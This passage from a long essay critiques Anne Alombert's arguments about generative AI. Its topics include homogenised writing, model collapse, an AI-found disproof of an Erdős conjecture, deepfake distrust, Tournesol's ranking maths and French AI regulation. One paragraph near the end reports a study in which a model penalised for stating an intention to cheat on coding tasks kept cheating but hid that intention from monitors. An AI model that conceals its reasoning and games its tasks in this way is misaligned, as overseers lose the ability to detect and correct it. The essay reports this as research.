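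Experiments support part of this. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers at a computing conference, summarises several of them. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that story writers who received ideas from a model wrote stories that were better but more alike. Barrett Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a chatbot to think of ideas also came up with more similar ones, although each felt more productive. The paper also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models left the core content intact but made the writing simpler and more uniform.

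These results are consistent with the trial in which practising with AI helped people write better cover letters. Each applicant gains from the help, but an employer with two hundred applications finds them hard to tell apart. No applicant has a reason to stop using AI, because one person writing a clumsier letter would not make the applications as a whole more varied. Alombert is therefore right to treat uniformity as a collective problem, which studies of individual users can easily miss.

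It's less clear that AI changes how people write or speak when they aren't using it. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, the essays became more alike because the tuned model supplied similar text, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. But Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, found that words ChatGPT tends to use, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in recorded talks and podcasts after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written by ChatGPT, but spontaneous conversation seems to have changed too.

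Picking up a word from a chatbot is far from thinking like one. Alombert links the two by citing the linguist Émile Benveniste, who argued in 1958 that categories of language condition categories of thought. His example was Aristotle, whose list of the basic kinds of being follows the grammar of Greek. But that example concerns grammar, which doesn't change when someone starts saying "delve".

### Training on generated text

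The last step is the loss of rare expressions as each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. If writers use an expression 1% of the time, and a new model learns only from 100 examples generated by an old one, the probability that none of the examples contains the expression is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The new model would then not learn to produce it, and neither would any model trained on the new one's output. With 1,000 examples, the risk falls to about 0.004%. But however large the collection, some expressions are so rare that they would be expected to appear in it only about once, and each of those has roughly the same 37% chance of vanishing. Researchers call this kind of decline "model collapse".

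In the 2026 conversation, Alombert cited a *Nature* article for the finding that quality deteriorates in this way and called the phenomenon "model autophagy disorder", a term that comes from a different paper. The *Nature* article is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024). In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly retrained a small language model on the output of its previous version. They distinguished an early stage, in which models lose rare material, from a late stage, in which the output no longer looks much like the original data.

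The other name comes from Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, first posted in July 2023, a year before the *Nature* article. They worked mainly with image generators and trained each one from scratch. Models that learned only from earlier models' images got worse within a few generations. Adding a fixed set of real images delayed the decline, and adding enough new real images each time prevented it. When the team favoured better-looking outputs, as people do when they choose what to post, quality held up but variety fell even faster.

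That result supports Alombert's argument better than the one she quotes. Models have kept improving as generated text has spread across the web, despite her warning that poor content will ruin them. A web full of attractive, competent and increasingly similar material is closer to what she fears for culture, and checking for mistakes would not reveal the similarity.

Later researchers have disagreed about what happens when real and generated data mix. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that many early experiments discarded the old data at every generation, which is unrealistic for internet data. When they let generated data accumulate alongside the real data, errors stopped growing. But Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that the harm generally persists in a mixture unless the generated share shrinks towards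 zero.

The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight definitions in the research. One requires only that a model do worse than one trained solely on human text, while another requires that its successors keep getting worse forever. Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic failure is unlikely, since developers keep their old data and filter the new, but they expect some rare material to disappear and say that nobody knows how much or how fast. Mathematical guarantees also have limits, and *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) contains a proof that some models can collapse badly even when the real data stays in the training set.

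Small languages are most at risk because generated text can swamp the little human text they have online. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) adds that automatic filters may remove authentic but unusual writing while letting generated text through. Alombert's feedback loop could plausibly cause English to lose rare expressions slowly, but it could work much faster in a language with a few thousand web pages.

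### A new theorem

In the same conversation, published on 2 June 2026, Alombert gave a new style of painting, a new philosophical concept and a new mathematical theorem as examples of the singular departures that move a culture forward. Thirteen days earlier, OpenAI (2026) had announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Placing the points in a suitable grid gives slightly more than n pairs when n is large. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed exponent above 1, the number of pairs is less than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. An OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements, at larger and larger sizes, with more pairs than n raised to a fixed exponent above 1. Alon, Bloom and colleagues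 (2026) checked the proof and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gowers called the solution a milestone, and another mathematician, Daniel Litt, said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

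This refutes Alombert's statement, in her 2025 essay, that algorithms do not generate novelty. The model applied known tools from number theory to a problem in geometry, and many good theorems come from using old tools in a new place. Some of her defenders might quote Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics and told Scientific American: "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming." But Alombert herself defines an invention as an original interpretation of the past that departs from the norm or from majority opinion, and the proof did depart from majority opinion, since most mathematicians had believed that Erdős was right. She could still insist that a program interprets nothing, so its proof isn't an invention. But then no theorem could count against her, and she would lose her reason for thinking that culture will stop changing.

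The result has already prompted further work. Will Sawin soon showed that the power can be at least 1.014114. Because so many people had become interested again, Senger published *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), an attempt on the other half of the question that he had mostly written between 2015 and 2021 before getting stuck. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), by October OpenAI had produced 372 more results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them, and almost all came from a single AI agent given a single prompt.

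Her argument from probability fails here for two reasons. First, a model's likely next step depends on all the preceding text, so after a long and strange chain of reasoning, the likely step can also be strange. Second, developers reward models for correct solutions, whether or not anyone has written anything similar. A program can try a hundred unpromising ideas and keep the one that works. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American that AIs can keep going for longer in "treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed.

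A man who asks ChatGPT for a best man's speech on the morning of the wedding takes the first or second draft, and nothing comparable to a proof checker rejects it for sounding like other wedding speeches. The disproof shows that AI can produce new theorems, but it doesn't change what the studies of stories and essays found about everyday mass use. Alombert's claim that such use makes people's writing more alike still describes a real tendency of uncertain size.

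Even the mathematics shows a hint of convergence. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second AI system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the same problem without internet access and arrived at the same central construction. This is weak evidence of uniformity, because the true answer limits which proofs are possible, and people also reach the same results independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus.

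### Being deceived and no longer believing

Alombert also worries about whether people can believe what they read. Generated texts are well formed whether or not they are true, and she compares them to the speeches of the sophists. She distinguishes disinformation, in which a false story or a faked video deceives somebody, from distrust (*défiance*), in which people know they can't tell generated content from the rest and so stop believing any of it. People who believe nothing can't be fooled, but they can't learn anything from anyone either, and she thinks no society lasts long like that.

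She compares this to Immanuel Kant's argument about lying, though she admits she is caricaturing him. If everyone lied, nobody would believe anything, and lying itself would become impossible. Kant was testing whether a person could want everyone to act on the same principle, not predicting that everyone would. In practice, the spread of lying would slow as trust fell, because lies are less useful when fewer people believe them. People may also respond to doubt by choosing their sources more carefully.

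Readers have never been able to tell whether a sentence is true from its appearance, so they trust an article because of the newspaper or journal that checked it. Low-quality generated content, or "AI slop", therefore does much of its damage by overwhelming the people who check. Alombert cites The Atlantic's *Science is Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which describes a machine-learning conference with so many submissions that AIs reviewed them, and some researchers received reviews quoting passages that weren't in their papers. Pangram, a company that makes detection software, estimated that 21% of the reviews for one such conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, were entirely AI-generated. Fortune (2026) reports that another, NeurIPS, received 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, up from 12,343 in 2023, and that a detection company, GPTZero, found invented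 citations in its papers. AI is only part of the reason for the growth, but readers who relied on peer review have good reason to rely on it less.

Recordings are a different case, because people used to treat them as evidence in themselves. Verdier predicted that within two or three years no recording will prove anything in court, because someone will always call it a fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested whether politicians benefit from similar claims in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). American politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but hardly any when it was a video. But the experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence.

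Research on deepfakes supports Alombert's distinction. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed about two thousand people in Britain versions of a faked video of Barack Obama. The fake was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. Readers' later behavior is harder to reconcile with her comparison to Kant. In a 2025 experiment by Filipe Campante and colleagues, *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung showed some of its readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from generated ones. Those readers trusted the news less afterwards, including the Süddeutsche itself, but they visited its website more often. Five months later, they were slightly more likely to be paying for the newspaper.

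## Contributive technology, regulation and the limits of alignment

Alombert wants to address distrust by changing how digital systems produce and select what people read. She thinks readers can trust Wikipedia because its contributors debate the articles under rules that anyone can look up, and she wants more systems to work that way. Her proposal assumes that algorithms can do good. Near the end of her 2025 book, in a sentence Lemoine quoted back to her, she blames artificial stupidity on exclusive control by near-monopolies and denies that algorithms make it inevitable, though the book's title hardly suggests that view.

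She also rejects the idea that the technology is neutral and people merely misuse it. In the 2026 conversation she described a video search tool she developed with some colleagues. It transcribes speech automatically, so a researcher can type in a word and jump to the moment when somebody says it. Similar technology can power a chatbot that gives stock answers without sources. Alombert attributes the difference to what each system is built to do and who pays for it, since a public institution wants people to learn and a company wants them to come back.

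But a chatbot's function can be harmful even when its business model isn't. In the Turkish mathematics trial, researchers supplied both chatbots and neither carried advertising, yet students who used the one that gave away answers learned less. Commercial incentives may explain why a company would choose such a design, but a well-meaning school could choose it by mistake.

French politicians largely share her diagnosis of social networks. In observations to the Constitutional Council in August, the French government (2026) said the networks' built-in features, combined with the vulnerability of young minds, harm minors, and it blamed a business model that maximizes engagement. A bill filed in the Sénat in March also attributes the danger more to how the platforms work than to access to them.

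### How Tournesol ranks videos

Alombert calls a technology *contributive* when its users help to make or select the content, and *hermeneutic* when it leaves room for judgement, different interpretations and collective deliberation. Her most detailed example is Tournesol, a non-profit platform that recommends YouTube videos and is led by the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang.

Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Tournesol* that a contributor chooses two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think more people should see. This is the only question by default, but contributors can also compare the videos on nine other criteria, such as whether they are reliable, clear, important, entertaining or likely to encourage better habits. The team preferred comparisons to ratings because people use rating scales differently. If mathematicians are strict and cooks are generous, a careful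 mathematics video could get a lower mark for reliability than a sloppy cooking video.

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software turns these comparisons into scores. The software first gives each account a level of trust between 0 and 1, to guard against one person opening a thousand accounts. An email address at the World Health Organization gets full trust, while an address from a provider that lets anyone create dozens gets none. Users can also vouch for each other. Someone with a trust of 1 who vouches for a single newcomer passes on about 0.13.

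Unknown accounts can still vote, but together they count for at most two votes on each video plus a tenth of the total trust of the people who rated it. If ten fully trusted people and a hundred unknown accounts publicly rate the same video, the hundred unknown accounts share three votes.

The software then looks for the scores that best fit each person's comparisons. If two videos' scores differ by d, the model expects the slider to be this far from the middle, as a fraction of the distance to the end:

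coth(d) − 1/d

Here coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. A slider halfway to the end corresponds to a difference of about 1.8, or slightly less after a correction that pulls all scores towards zero. This also lets the software score pairs that nobody has compared, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C has implicitly ranked A above C.

Next, the software puts everyone's scores on a common scale, using up to a hundred of the most active trusted users as a reference. Tournesol then combines each video's scores by taking approximately the 20th percentile instead of the average. Suppose ten equally trusted people score two videos. Seven give the first video 6 and three give it −4, while everyone gives the second video 2. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2, but the second ranks higher because its 20th percentile is 2 and the first video's is −4. A final formula converts the results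 to a scale from −100 to 100.

An engagement-based ranking uses people's behaviour to decide what to recommend, so a man who can't stop watching street fights has, in effect, voted for more of them. To vote for them on Tournesol, he would have to decide that other people should watch them too. In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, a critic says that maximizing retention favours "sensationalist, divisive, and angering content".

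However, Tournesol's preference for consensus fits badly with Alombert's philosophy. She wants to protect singular works, which a culture may take decades to understand, but a video that three people in ten strongly dislike scores poorly under this formula, however much the other seven love it. The trust system also gives more weight to people with institutional email addresses. These are reasonable defences against propaganda and fake accounts, but they make Tournesol better at finding good explanations of vaccines than at finding art as unconventional as Marcel Duchamp's.

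It is also small. Hoang and colleagues report that by September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of some 35,000 videos, an average of about nineteen comparisons per user and eleven per video. In 2019, people watched a billion hours of YouTube a day, 70% of which came from the site's own recommendations. The team tested the calculation on simulated users and reported that several active users liked it, but did not systematically collect feedback or measure whether viewers became better informed.

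### When a language model helps people deliberate

Alombert's political example is Pol.is, a platform on which people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support across the groups. She argues that Pol.is and Wikipedia are true innovations because in the age of print nobody could deliberate with thousands of people or write an encyclopedia with millions. She does not consider ChatGPT a true innovation, because people could already write novels and recipes.

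An experiment by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind is a problem for this contrast. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), small groups of people in Britain discussed divisive political questions through a language model. Each person wrote an opinion, and the model drafted several group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the program returned the one with the best combined ranking. The members criticised it and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

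By Alombert's definitions this system is contributive, since its users supply, judge and help revise the content. It is also generative and comes from one of the companies she criticises. It meets her test for innovation, because no team of mediators could draft and redraft statements for thousands of small groups within minutes. She could answer that the participants handed over the work of finding a compromise, and the experiment didn't test whether they became better or worse at doing it themselves. This raises a fair question about proletarianization, but the same question applies to Pol.is, where software also finds the common ground.

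Alombert has taken different positions on whether generative AI can be contributive. In her *Cahiers* article, she allows that it could support new kinds of collective writing, citing Judith Deschamps's work with elderly people. In the 2026 conversation, however, she said that the alternative lay in other algorithmic technologies, not in another form of today's generative AI. Her earlier position is more convincing, because whether a system is contributive depends on what its users can do with the output, and a language model can be part of such a system.

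### The proposals and who would have to act

Viewers have to find and install a browser extension to see Tournesol's recommendations on YouTube's home page. *Algorithmic pluralism*, a proposal that the National Digital Council developed while Alombert was a member, would open commercial networks to such projects. The networks would have to accept recommendation algorithms made by others, including newspapers, public institutions and groups of citizens, and each user would choose one. In *Assurer nos libertés à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, a note for the council, Alombert (2024) connected the idea with media pluralism.

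The États généraux de l'information, a national consultation on the future of news, endorsed the proposal in September 2024, and a National Assembly inquiry into TikTok later took it up. It has not become law, and French legislators seem to be moving in another direction. *Rapport d'information* (Lafon, Evren and Robert, 2026) made 56 recommendations to the Senate in July, none of which would let users choose an outside algorithm. They would instead make platforms and AI providers editorially responsible for how they configure their algorithms, and oblige video platforms to promote services of general interest. In January the National Assembly had added an article on recommendation systems to its bill on minors, following an amendment that treated recommending posts as a form of publishing. In May the deputy Paul Midy filed a separate bill on pluralism of opinion, *Proposition de loi visant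 à garantir le respect de l'expression pluraliste* (Midy, 2026), which went to committee.

Editorial responsibility and algorithmic pluralism can conflict. If TikTok is liable for what it recommends, it has a good reason to refuse a third party's algorithm unless the third party accepts the liability. Pluralism also depends on users choosing an algorithm, and people who scroll without ever deciding to see another page are unlikely to compare ranking systems. Most will probably keep the default. Somebody has to choose that default, and this is the kind of nudge that Alombert dislikes.

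*Unbundling*, a proposal championed by Maria Luisa Stasi of the free-expression group Article 19, would use competition law to enforce pluralism. A regulator would make each social network separate hosting posts from ranking them and let rival services do the ranking, much as telephone monopolies had to open their lines to competitors. CNNum's *Cultiver la richesse des réseaux* (2024) also called for opening up the networks. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to work with smaller ones on request, but doesn't extend this to social networks. Privacy is a serious difficulty, because a rival service may need to read posts by a user's friends, who never agreed to it. Facebook's sharing of data with outside apps led to the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

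The *right to configure*, which the council proposed in 2022, would be less demanding for the companies, which would keep their own algorithms but let users adjust them. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some of this. The largest platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling. Instagram extended its recommendation settings to the main feed in June 2026, but according to Begeek's *Algorithme*, users still couldn't ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

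Australia plans to let users switch to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they have chosen. Three Australian researchers, cited in Guillaud (2026), *L'interrupteur algorithmique, une fausse bonne idée ?*, object that this offers users a choice between a bad selection and a flood of posts. Recommendation systems also help demote harmful material, so turning them off can make a feed worse. This is a good argument for Alombert's version, in which people choose among several ways of ranking.

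She would also extend the Digital Services Act's ban on deceptive interfaces to chatbots and count their use of "I" as a deception. Developers would have to change how their chatbots speak. No French or EU body appears to have adopted this proposal. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, but Alombert considers this disclosure too weak. Lafon and colleagues want the obligations of very large platforms to apply to AI platforms, which could bring chatbots under the ban. A regulator would still have to agree that a chatbot's use of "I" is deceptive.

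Alombert's most ambitious economic proposal comes from her 2024 book with the economist Gaël Giraud. Large generative AI companies would pay into a democratically run common fund to finance good content, contributive platforms and collaborative algorithms. She argues that the companies took their material from Wikipedia's volunteers as well as from professional authors, and that paying each contributor would be complicated. France already has a similar levy on phones and storage devices to compensate for private copying, with a quarter of the money reserved for cultural projects.

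No such AI fund exists. The closest ideas in the Senate report are a fund for the press, paid for by regulators' fines, and new European rules to help rights holders license their work to AI companies. A common fund would reach people whom licences don't cover, such as the volunteer who corrected an article on Belgian railways. But its income would presumably grow with the companies' revenues, so contributive projects would depend on the success of the industry they are supposed to replace.

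Finally, Alombert wants developers to give up on artificial general intelligence and build small models for tasks that people have collectively decided to automate. The models would run locally and learn from controlled data. Lemoine pointed out that a model with three to seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can run on a personal computer. At four bits each, seven billion parameters take up about 3.5 gigabytes. Verdier added that farmers, lawyers and factories don't need a model that knows everything about everyone.

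This is already a practical choice for many businesses, and it requires no new law. It is less convincing as a replacement for large models. Lemoine also mentioned *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. If good small models come from large ones, somebody still has to build the large ones. Abandoning general systems would also mean giving up work that specialized models can't do, such as disproving a conjecture by Erdős, and Alombert doesn't account for that loss.

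French policy on minors has meanwhile concentrated on keeping them off social networks. Even the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, the successor to Alombert's council, took up age checks in *Protection des mineurs en ligne par le contrôle de l'âge* (2026).

### Aligned with whose values?

In AI research, *alignment* means getting a system to act in accordance with intended goals or values. The subject came up in June 2026 because Lemoine and Verdier spoke well of Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Alombert agreed that it matters to align AI systems with moral values, but said that people must first be able to agree on those values. She also did not find it very moral to give adolescents a chatbot that says "I" and that they don't understand, to capture their attention, feelings and data, even if the company had aligned it perfectly with its own idea of morality. She wanted a discussion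 of whether to offer such a service to adolescents at all, and under what safeguards.

Verdier had described Anthropic's "constitutional AI" as an effort to align models with the Constitution of the United States, but the company wrote its own constitution, which strengthens Alombert's point. Anthropic has also tried something close to what she asks for. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues describe how about a thousand Americans used Pol.is to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and how the researchers then trained a model on the result. A contributive technology can therefore help to decide a model's values. But the participants voted only on how the chatbot should behave, not on whether to release it to fourteen-year-olds.

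Alombert pointed out that drug companies study side effects before they sell a product to millions of people, and she asked why digital companies don't. She thinks social networks have shown what happens when companies skip these studies.

Part of this is feasible. The four-week trial of chatbots and loneliness was the kind of study she has in mind, and OpenAI helped run it more than two years after releasing ChatGPT. It could have run a smaller one before the release. But a drug stays the same after approval, while a company can change a chatbot every few weeks, so regulators would have to decide which changes need a new trial. The comparison with drugs also fits her worries about culture poorly. No trial on a thousand people can show what happens to a language when a billion people use the same few models. A gradual release, with some schools or regions starting later, would be more informative.

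Alombert's emphasis on who chooses the values leaves out a technical problem that exists under any ownership, including a cooperative's. Developers can agree on what they want from a model and still fail to get it. They often read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, partly to catch it cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that cheated on programming tasks with a penalty for writing down an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped mentioning the intention but kept cheating.

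Tournesol had a much milder problem of this kind. Its contributors mostly rate good videos, and the software gave unrated videos a score of zero, so a random video looked as good as the average recommended one. The team corrected this by assuming that only 15% of rated videos are worse than a random one. People could find and fix the fault because the scoring system was simple and its code was open. Such a fault is much harder to find in a large language model, which supports Alombert's case for small models, though she doesn't make this argument herself.

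Like Alombert, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want AI systems tested before release. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

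This debate is mainly about severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Alombert asks how ordinary use affects people's attention, relationships and ability to write. A chatbot that refuses every request for help making a weapon could still leave a lonely teenager lonelier, so a regulator would need to test for both kinds of harm.

She also calls for technological diversity, with many systems suited to local needs instead of a few, however well aligned, that near-monopolies deploy worldwide. Diversity would limit the damage from any one company's bad decision and might slow the spread of uniform prose. It would also make the drug-style trials she proposes much harder to run, because a regulator can't examine thousands of chatbots as thoroughly as a handful. Exempting small, specialised tools would help, but the exemption could also cover products that need testing,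 such as companion apps for teenagers.
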